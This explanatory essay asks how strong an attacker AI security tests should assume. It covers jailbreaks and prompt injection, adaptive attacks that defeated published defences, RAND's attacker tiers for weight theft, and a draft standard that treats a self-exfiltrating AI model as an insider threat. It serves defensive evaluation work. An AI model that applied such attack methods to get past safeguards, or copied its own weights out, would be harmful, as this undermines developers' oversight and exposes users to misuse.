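# Choosing how strong an attacker AI security tests should assume

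## What it means to assume an attacker

AI security testing is the practice of attacking an AI system under controlled conditions to find out how well its protections hold. The companies that build the largest AI models run these tests before and after they release a model, and government institutes and independent research groups run their own. The testers stand in for unknown attackers, so whoever designs the test has to decide what those attackers can do, how long they will keep trying and how many of them there are. These decisions define the assumed attacker. If a system holds up against one assumed attacker, that is only weak evidence that it would hold up against a stronger one.

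The target of the attack is a model, a computer program that produces text, code or images in response to what a user types, called a prompt. Most current models learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A model's weights, a very large set of numbers, hold what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Most customers of a commercial model have no access to its weights. They send prompts over the internet to a copy that the developer runs, so the developer can put safeguards between the customer and the model.

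*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set of safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate programs that block harmful requests and answers. The developer can also add identity checks, bans for users who keep making suspicious requests, cash rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, and frequent repairs.

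A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field, so an attacker can reuse it instead of starting again with each question. To find jailbreaks before criminals do, developers use red teams, which are people or programs assigned to break through the safeguards. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the term comes from military war games in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams", and it reached AI through cybersecurity.

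Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that resisted universal jailbreaks from one group of attackers but not from another. The safeguard was a pair of classifiers, a lightweight one that screened all traffic and a better one that examined whatever the first had flagged. Red-teamers were offered bounties for making the guarded model answer eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After 569,000 queries, they had found five attacks that worked on more than five of the questions, but none that worked on all eight in detail similar to an unguarded model's. A footnote adds that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

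The same team then built another system for everyday use, and it did better. In about 1,736 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts, red teamers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This is a strong result, but the same kind of red teaming had also found no universal jailbreak in the earlier pair of classifiers. The result supports a claim about attackers like the bounty hunters, but it doesn't show how the newer system would fare against the experts and their tools.

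In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared a random attacker with a skilled one. In the summer of 2026 they tested the flagship models of four companies with two pools of attacks built from the same 67 components. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields of weapons and cyber misuse. The random pool contained 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 (6% of attacks tried) and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (2%), while the expert's pool contained 385 (77%) and 231 (46%). Both pools did well and badly in the same places, so the expert's skill made the attacks more reliable but did not reveal a new kind of weakness.

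Neither pool contained a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But all 1,500 attacks were static, meaning that nobody revised them in response to the model's replies, as an adaptive attacker would. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because they are expensive, but note that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which covered 7,826 harmful requests, static disguises almost never worked, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive. The study counted successes on single requests, not reusable jailbreaks, so it does not contradict the leaderboard, but it does show that a static test can miss many attacks that would work. Static tests are also common in work on AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Most evaluations there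 use a fixed attack, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue that the failure rate testers observe depends on the attacker's knowledge, capabilities, strategy and budget of interactions. They conclude that anyone who bases a decision on that rate should state which attacker the test assumed, the test budget and the lines of attack left out.

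### Capability, effort and frequency

Describing an attacker means choosing three settings. Capability covers the attacker's skill, knowledge of the subject and of the defence, access, and tools. A stranger with an ordinary account and an employee who has read the classifier's design documents differ in capability even if they are equally clever. Effort is how much time and money the attacker spends and how many times they try. Frequency is how many attempts of a given strength occur in a given period.

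*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) divides capability and effort into six attributes. Capability covers technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity and operational infrastructure, while effort covers financial capacity and time horizon. The taxonomy omits frequency because it profiles one kind of attacker at a time and does not count attackers.

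The amount of effort an attacker is assumed to make can by itself determine whether a system passes a test. Cunningham and colleagues tested several systems, including a single classifier that read each answer together with the request behind it. Red-teamers found one attack on this classifier that answered all eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model, and finding it took 100 hours. If they had stopped after two working weeks, the paper would have reported no such attack.

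Clymer and colleagues keep effort and frequency apart in their model of risk. They write the expected yearly harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage that a successful attempt does, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after t hours of work. Capability enters through p. Their attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a more skilled one would have a curve that rises sooner. Safeguards act on p as well, by stretching it out: the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after extra hours spent on evasion.

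Suppose a developer will release a chatbot only if it expects fewer than one successful jailbreak in ten years. It assumes that 100 amateurs try each year, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success per hour and gives up after ten hours. Each amateur then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and together they succeed about once a century, so the chatbot passes. Changing one setting at a time shows how much this result depends on each.

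| Assumed attacker | Chance per hour | Hours each | Attackers per year | Expected successes per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.01 | Pass |
| Higher capability | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 | about 1 | Fail |
| Higher effort | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | about 1 | Fail |
| Higher frequency | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 | about 1 | Fail |

The safeguard is the same in every row. A single tester with an amateur's skill and patience would fail 9,999 times out of 10,000 in the last row, just as in the first. A developer can test the effect of more skill or time by hiring better testers or paying them for longer, but red teaming can't show how many people outside will try, so that number has to come from another source.

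The arithmetic also assumes that attackers work alone, which favors the developer. Clymer and colleagues point out that people with no harmful purpose may find a jailbreak and share it. A novice's chance of success then depends on the skill of whoever found it.

Developers often leave these settings vague. Zhang searched the published safety policies of twelve developers, as of April 2026, for descriptions of the people who might misuse a model for weapons or cyberattacks. Three (Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia) contained no description, and several others used labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them. Magic, a small developer, gave the most specific description, but it covered only capability and effort. It described a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to spend and $1 million worth of computing.

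### Misuse of the product and theft of the weights

Misuse means getting harmful help from the model through the service that the developer sells. Anyone who can open an account can try, and each attempt costs little, so the developer should expect many attackers, most of them weak. The developer keeps some control because it can monitor traffic, close accounts and fix a vulnerability after someone has exploited it.

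Theft of the weights means copying the model itself out of the developer's computers. Zhang, who writes mainly about models whose weights the developer publishes, points out that outsiders can switch off the filters and monitoring, retrain the model until it no longer refuses, and work unobserved, and that the developer cannot recall the copies. The same is true after a theft, so one successful theft undoes every safeguard against misuse, at least for whoever holds the copy.

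Stealing model weights from a well-defended company takes far more than an account and some patience, so the concern is a few strong attackers. RAND, a policy research organisation, gives the security of weights its own threat model and sorts possible thieves into five tiers, from amateurs to the most capable states. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a programme to protect AI systems from the overwhelming majority of attackers, with the option of securing them even against the most capable states. The British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to name the attackers they have considered when they set requirements for misuse safeguards. It does not cover theft.

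Preventing misuse of a model and protecting its weights can call for different assumptions about the attacker. According to the passage Zhang quotes from Google DeepMind's policy, the people with low or medium resources who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to pose a substantial threat to its weights. The division is not strict, though, because Anthropic's policy also considers moderately resourced teams with expert backing that might misuse a model for weapons, and such a team can open an account as easily as anyone else.

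### Assuming too little and assuming too much

A developer that assumes too weak an attacker gets false assurance. In its survey of red-teaming tools, CSET compares the problem to testing a bank vault. A bank that fears cat burglars will give its testers lockpicks and rope, while one that fears a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the door will give them personnel files. If the tools don't match the real threat, the bank may feel safer than it is. "Too weak" can therefore also mean having the wrong kind of strength, since a test by an expert lockpicker doesn't show whether an employee could be persuaded to open the door.

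Assuming too strong an attacker also causes problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers still cannot fully prevent their models from carrying out even well-known and overtly harmful requests. An attacker with unlimited skill and time will therefore probably beat every system on the market, and a test that every system fails cannot help a buyer or regulator tell a careful developer from a careless one. Network security faced the same problem in 2004, when *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* extrapolated an attacker from the internet worms of the day and concluded that designing systems to survive it unimpaired was unlikely to succeed. It proposed the more reasonable goal of slowing the failure down so that people had time to step in.

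If a developer tries to meet the stronger standard by blocking more, it also hinders legitimate users. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic expected to block a range of high-risk cyber work until it had better ways to limit access to trustworthy users. This included penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems), which security professionals do every day. Better classifiers can reduce unnecessary refusals. An earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues count among the reasons it was hard to deploy. The newest generation refuses about 0.05%.

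*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors in tests of what a model can do, and the same reasoning applies to tests of safeguards. An evaluation that misses a danger can lead to risky decisions. One that is too strict can needlessly hold back useful models, and the evaluators may also lose the trust they will need when a real risk appears.

There are three main proposals for how strong an attacker to assume. The first is to test against the strongest attacker possible, because a safeguard that stops that attacker will also stop weaker ones. The second is to name a class of attacker, such as a lone novice or a criminal gang, and require the safeguard to stop that class. The third is to choose the attacker by probability, as structural engineers do when they design a building for a wind so strong that it has only a small, stated chance of occurring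 in any year.

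## The case for testing against the strongest possible attacker

The first proposal comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. Armies carried codebooks into the field, where the enemy could easily capture them, so his second rule was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned its design. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can change whenever they like, has to stay secret. For a security test, Kerckhoffs's principle means that the attacker gets the full design of the defence.

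The American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the principle a mathematical form in 1949. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, he assumed that the enemy knows every way the system can encipher a message and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe". He also thought it realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to learn how the system works eventually.

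Shannon then asked how secure a cipher would be against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. He proved that perfect secrecy, in which the enemy learns nothing new about a message's contents by intercepting it, is possible but requires as many possible keys as there are possible messages. Ciphers with shorter keys usually have a unique solution once the enemy has intercepted enough text. Their security then depends on the work needed to find that solution, which Shannon studied separately as "practical secrecy". A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, far too many for anyone to try.

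### Why cryptographers count impractical attacks

Cryptographers call a cipher broken long before anyone can use the attack to read messages. In *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Schneier counts any method that takes less work than trying every key as a break. If trying every key takes 2^128 encryptions, an attack that takes 2^110 is a break, even though 2^110 is more than a billion trillion trillion. Such an attack is evidence that the cipher does not perform as advertised. It also removes the reason for trusting the 2^128 figure, which was that nobody knew a shortcut.

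The history of SHA-1 shows why this strictness is useful. SHA-1 is a hash function, which condenses a file into a short fingerprint, and digital signatures rely on different files having different fingerprints. In February 2005, Schneier reported in *SHA-1 Broken* that three researchers could find two inputs with the same fingerprint in 2^69 operations, about 2,000 times fewer than the 2^80 needed by brute force. In *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1* (Schneier, 2005), he told ordinary users not to panic, but he also quoted a National Security Agency saying, "Attacks always get better; they never get worse."

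Attacks on SHA-1 did get better. Researchers later produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. They warned that a fraudster could get someone to sign a low-rent contract and then attach the signature to a high-rent one, according to The Hacker News in *SHA-1 Cryptographic Algorithm* (2022). By then the replacement of SHA-1 was well under way. NIST, the American standards agency, had urged a rapid move to newer functions for signatures in 2006, and it plans to finish phasing SHA-1 out at the end of 2030. Replacing a defence can take 25 years, so it helps to learn about a weakness while the attack is still impractical.

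### The same rule in machine learning

Machine learning researchers adopted the rule through work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) told researchers to follow Kerckhoffs and assume an attacker who knows everything about the defence. They also explained why random testing is a poor substitute for an attacker. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but someone looking for it may find it quickly.

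They give a common definition of what a test should measure:

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], taken over every x′ with D(x, x′) < ε

Here x is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. The attacker replaces x with x′, and L measures how wrong the model's answer f(x′) is. D is the distance between x and x′, which can be at most ε. E is the average of L over ordinary inputs, and max means that each input is given the most damaging change allowed. A tester who misses that change will underestimate the average, and the defence will look better than it is.

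Researchers made this mistake for years. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven disrupted the signal that standard attacks use to search for errors, but left most of the errors in place. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within the limits each defence's paper had set for the attacker.

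By 2020 nearly all authors were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017, but many of these tests were inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen recent defences they picked, using simpler attacks than the defences' own authors had tried. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. A common mistake was to reuse an attack adapted to an older defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own.

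A few defences survived. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks generated against it as it learns. Their attacks cut one such model's accuracy to 47%, but cut accuracy to zero for several of the other defences. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other kinds of attack. Some defences come with a mathematical proof, but it typically covers only changes too small for the eye to notice.

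### *The Attacker Moves Second*

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that researchers forgot this lesson when they turned to language models. They found that most papers tested their defences against a fixed list of old attacks or with a generic attack program given little computing power. They considered this worse than the practice of a decade earlier.

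They chose twelve published defences. Some were against jailbreaks and others against prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page to make an AI assistant that reads it do something its user did not ask for. Three defences added instructions to the prompt, three trained the model on known attacks, four used a separate detector, and two relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about.

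For each defence, the team picked whichever of its four attack methods seemed most likely to work. Three were automated: a search guided by the model's gradients, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, and an evolutionary search in which a language model kept rewriting earlier attempts. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. All four involve proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping what works and trying again.

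The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, while most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Against one model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The table gives results for the evolutionary search on 80 prompt-injection cases, with at most 800 queries per case. The static attack is a single fixed template.

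| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
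| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the static attack every time, even with no defence. A developer who added any of these defences to it and ran only the static test would have seen a perfect score and learned nothing about the defence. Successful adaptive attacks took few queries, with a median of 13 to 46 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38 to 110 for GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence.

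The search beat MELON 76% of the time on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, without being told how MELON works, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and the code. Knowing the design, as Kerckhoffs's assumption says an attacker will, therefore helped the search, but the defence already failed most of the time without that knowledge.

The human results need more care because a scenario counted as a success if any one contestant got through once. By that measure, the contestants succeeded in all 29 scenarios where a comparison was possible. The automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

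The success rate per submission also reveals differences between defences that the overall verdict leaves out. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions worked against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without MELON and 0.4% worked with it. In another, PromptGuard seemed to make things worse, with the rate rising from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates are rough because contestants varied in skill. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence which fails against any adaptive attack is not robust, and by that standard both MELON and PromptGuard failed. But a developer who expected only a handful of attempts would want to know that MELON may have stopped most attacks and PromptGuard may have stopped none.

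### A bound that needs no forecast

The best argument for testing against the strongest possible attacker is that testers don't have to predict who will attack, how skilled they will be or how long they will keep trying. Any weaker assumption relies on these predictions, but attackers have good reason to hide this information and can change their plans once they see the defence.

The formula of Clymer and colleagues for yearly harm, R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, shows what a worst-case bound would save. Suppose a developer could prove that p(t), the chance of success after t hours, never exceeds some number q, whatever the attacker's skill and however long they work. Then the integral cannot exceed q either, and

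R ≤ a × D × q

The developer no longer needs to know f(t), the time that attackers will invest, or anything about their skill. It still needs a rough idea of a, the number of attempts per year, unless q is zero or extremely small.

In cryptography, q can be extremely small. An attacker who tried 2^80 of the 2^128 possible keys would have about a 1 in 280 trillion chance of finding the right one. So a forecast of the number of attackers could be wrong by a factor of a million without mattering much.

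Some designs for AI assistants come close to this kind of guarantee. In a "plan-then-execute" system, the model decides which actions to take before it reads any outside text, so instructions hidden in that text cannot change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their tests because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. But they note that the designs suit only some tasks and make the assistant noticeably less useful. For example, an assistant cannot plan every action in advance if it has to read an email to find out what to do next.

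Where no such guarantee exists, the same reasoning counts against relying on an attacker's practical problems. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* lists several, such as having to compete with other criminals for the same hijacked computers, and concludes for each that the designer still has to plan for an attacker who overcomes it.

### Why the worst case is hard to find

The main objection is that nobody knows how to find the worst case for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this point in a workshop paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Two of the four, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second* and the 2020 study of thirteen defences, so the objection does not come from opponents of strong attacks.

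Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, so researchers allow only small changes to the original, up to the limit ε in the formula above. Jailbreaks have no natural counterpart to ε. The developer wants the model never to produce harmful content, whatever the prompt, so the attacker may use any prompt. Researchers often let the attacker retrain the model as well, which they would have considered cheating in the image problem.

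The L in the formula is also hard to specify because there is no formal definition of a harmful answer. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge, and an attack may fool the judge as well as the target. Even a clearly harmful answer may not reveal a weakness. If someone pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is dangerous but the attacker has gained nothing.

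Even with a definition, the tester would have to search for the worst case. A program can gradually adjust the numbers that make up an image, and automated attacks consistently found the worst cases for simple classifiers. Words can't be adjusted gradually, and Rando and colleagues describe the equivalent search over prompts as close to random. People still find better attacks than programs do, but they are expensive and vary in skill. Commercial developers also update their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat the test.

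A test therefore shows only the minimum that the strongest attacker can do. Nasr and colleagues accept this, writing that the most a tester can do is try hard to break a defence and fail. But it is unclear how hard a tester must try. Most of the teams behind the thirteen defences of 2020 had run adaptive attacks and believed they had tried hard. In practice, "the strongest possible attacker" means the strongest one the testers could hire or build, which differs between laboratories.

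Nearly every defense fails when skilled testers attack it. Rando and colleagues grant that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. Safeguards have become stronger since then, as Anthropic's newer classifiers show. Under a strict worst-case standard, though, their record only means that nobody has found a universal jailbreak yet. Stopping weak attackers also doesn't count under this standard. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors useful, if limited, because they block some unsophisticated attacks. Most people who try to misuse a public chatbot may well be unsophisticated. A developer could also pass by making the model refuse everything, including harmless requests.

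### Limiting the attacker's access or budget

Supporters can reply that a worst-case attacker can still have limits. Carlini and colleagues said in 2019 that a meaningful defence has to put "reasonable constraints" on the attacker, who could otherwise alter the model's weights. They argued that a claim of security without stated limits is often either impossible to test or trivially false. Rando and colleagues recommend well-defined problems for scientific work, such as artificial versions of the jailbreak problem in which the attacker can add only a prefix of fixed length. Such a restriction makes progress measurable, but real attackers will ignore it.

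Limiting the attacker's access to the model is more realistic. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the weights and can observe everything inside the model. The other two levels are black-box, where the attacker can only send prompts and sees either the model's numerical scores or just its final answer. A defence that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a black-box one, but the reverse isn't always true.

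Limiting the attacker's access gives up little of the original position. Kerckhoffs also limited it when he let the enemy have everything except the key, and a developer can check what an ordinary account reveals without predicting who will open one. It is harder to decide what may count as a key. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A password meets these conditions, but model weights do not, because a developer cannot easily replace a model or recall a stolen copy. A misuse test that allows only black-box access therefore assumes that nobody has stolen the weights, and the reliability of that assumption depends on how well the developer can predict theft.

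Limiting the attacker's budget is a much bigger concession. Nasr and colleagues tried to avoid it by assuming an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept a defence if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver, but not if a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can break it in 24 hours. Their own search still stopped at 800 queries, and they believe a larger budget, such as several parallel searches, would have raised the success rates against GPT-5 Mini.

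In cryptography the exact budget hardly matters, because an attack on a good cipher needs far more work than anyone can do, and a designer can set the limit anywhere in between. Nobody has shown such a gap for language models. A limit of 10 queries would turn many of the failures in the table into passes, while a limit of 800 would leave them as failures. To justify one limit over the other, a developer has to make claims about who the attackers are and how much effort they are willing to make. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* (2004) also ended up making a forecast about attackers, even if a cautious one. It began by granting its attacker "unlimited power" but finished with a budget of a million computers for 100 hours, or 100,000 computers for 100 days.

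So this reply means granting the point about effort, but the rest of the rule still applies. A developer can set a budget and still give testers the full design of the safeguards, as Nasr and colleagues recommend for human red teams, and let them revise their attacks as they learn. Given the record up to 2020, the developer should also have the attacks done by someone other than the safeguards' designers.

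## The case for testing against a named class of attacker

Any limit on an attacker's time or number of tries depends on a belief about who will attack. Under the second proposal, the developer states that belief before the test begins by naming a class of attacker and describing it in enough detail for a tester to imitate. The developer then checks whether the safeguards stop that class. The test doesn't cover stronger attackers, who may still get through.

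Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a data and testing company, argue for a similar approach to misuse research in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. They want red teams to imitate what real attackers might do. They list questions to settle first: what the attackers want the model to do and why, how many of them there are, how much computing power they have, whether they know which model they are dealing with, and whether they can keep querying it.

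Naming the attacker can rule out whole kinds of test. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker with an ordinary account should get a limited number of queries, because the developer may close the account or fix the weakness. An attacker who holds the weights should be free to retrain the model, because someone who stole them could do so. A test that hands over the weights but forbids retraining represents almost no real attacker, although developers may still learn something from it. Nasr and colleagues asked whether a defence works at all, whereas Wang and colleagues want to know whether a product is safe in use, where account bans are part of the defence.

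### RAND's five tiers of attacker

The most widely used set of named attackers concerns theft. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorted operations against AI companies into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint the definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. The budget in each row is an upper limit for a single operation.

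| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | SL3 |
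| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

The OC3 row describes outsiders. The tier also includes insiders, such as a senior member of the research team, who have much less money and expertise but already have access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

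A tier describes an operation rather than the organisation behind it. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks whoever happens to be vulnerable, and as OC3 when it spends months on one company. To work out which tier it faces, a developer therefore has to consider both who might attack it and how badly they want its model.

RAND chose defences by first estimating what each class of attacker could do. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights. The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method would be for a single operation by an attacker in each tier against an average technology company. RAND generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1, then adjusted the result after further rounds of consultation. Eight of the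 38 methods scored 1 for the three lower tiers and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. A company can leave those eight out if it is planning for criminals and disgruntled staff but not for states.

The levels are cumulative and quickly become expensive. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. SL2 requires outside reviews. At SL3 the company hires an elite external red team, funds it well, gives it the design and the code, and has it also play an insider. At SL4 the testers need experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, and they continually try to steal the weights. Naming the attacker therefore lets a company work out how good its testers have to be, which the worst-case approach left open.

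Judgments about whether a system can stop an attacker are firmer for weak attackers than for strong ones. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND accordingly says that a system at one of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, but that an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

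The tiers describe attackers, so other researchers can reuse them for assets besides model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five tiers to the theft of research ideas, such as a more efficient way of training a model. Ideas are harder to protect than weights because they exist in conversations, notes and people's heads. A company might choose the fourth tier for its weights and the second for its ideas, and an outsider could then tell which thieves it expects to stop in each case.

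### A draft standard for the top tier

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the highest level into requirements. Its authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from AI companies and government specialists. The preliminary draft, dated March 2026, adopts the OC5 attacker, which has 1,000 people and $1 billion. It supplements a NIST catalogue of security controls, so an organisation that already follows the catalogue can see what it would have to add.

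The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. The aim is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The weights would sit in "enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections, and only code the company has tested and signed could run there. Nobody could enter the most sensitive rooms alone.

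A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave would protect the weights even if every other measure failed. This works because weights are so large. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying two terabytes would take 23 days, which gives defenders time to notice. The limit also hinders training a model across several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether such training would remain practical.

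RAND's 2024 levels concern theft. The draft also covers sabotage, and it counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, though it doesn't yet include measures specific to such a model.

A company could faithfully follow the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues and still be open to the attacker it names. They are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They also require companies to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but say the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

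No company is thought to be near SL5, which RAND described in 2024 as not currently possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that would run finished models, but with limited connectivity and fixed software. A 2026 newsletter essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at broadly SL3, with a few measures closer to SL4.

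That estimate is one writer's judgement, not an audit result, and some of the essay's own evidence suggests a lower level. In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights, but an SL3 company should be able to stop criminal syndicates and its own employees, and this incident does not suggest an attacker that strong.

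### Scoring an attack under the Common Criteria

Security engineers were defining classes of attacker long before AI companies needed to. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems, and about 30 countries take part in a scheme to recognise the resulting certificates. Under the standard, a laboratory looks for ways to break the product and scores what each would require of an attacker, without describing the attacker by occupation. Version 3.1 of the evaluation manual (2017) bases the score on five factors.

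| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
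| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made kinds 9 |

The laboratory adds up the points. If the total is below 10, an attacker of "basic" potential could succeed. An attack takes "enhanced-basic" potential at 10 to 13 points, "moderate" at 14 to 19, and "high" at 20 to 24. An attack that scores 25 or more is beyond even an attacker of "high" potential.

For example, a laboratory might test a device that stores the encryption keys for a model's weights and find an attack that would take an expert (6 points) seven weeks (7). The attacker would also need design documents that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3), moderate access to the device (4) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 24, so the attack requires high potential. If the laboratory finds no attack with a lower total, the maker can claim that the device resists attackers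 of moderate potential, but not those of high potential.

Now suppose someone publishes the method with software that automates most of it. A proficient attacker (3) could then finish within a week (1) using public information (0). Access and equipment still add 4 points each, so the total falls from 24 to 12, and an enhanced-basic attacker can now break the same device. Smart card evaluators deal with this by scoring the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it. The same split would suit universal jailbreaks, which can be hard to find and very easy to reuse.

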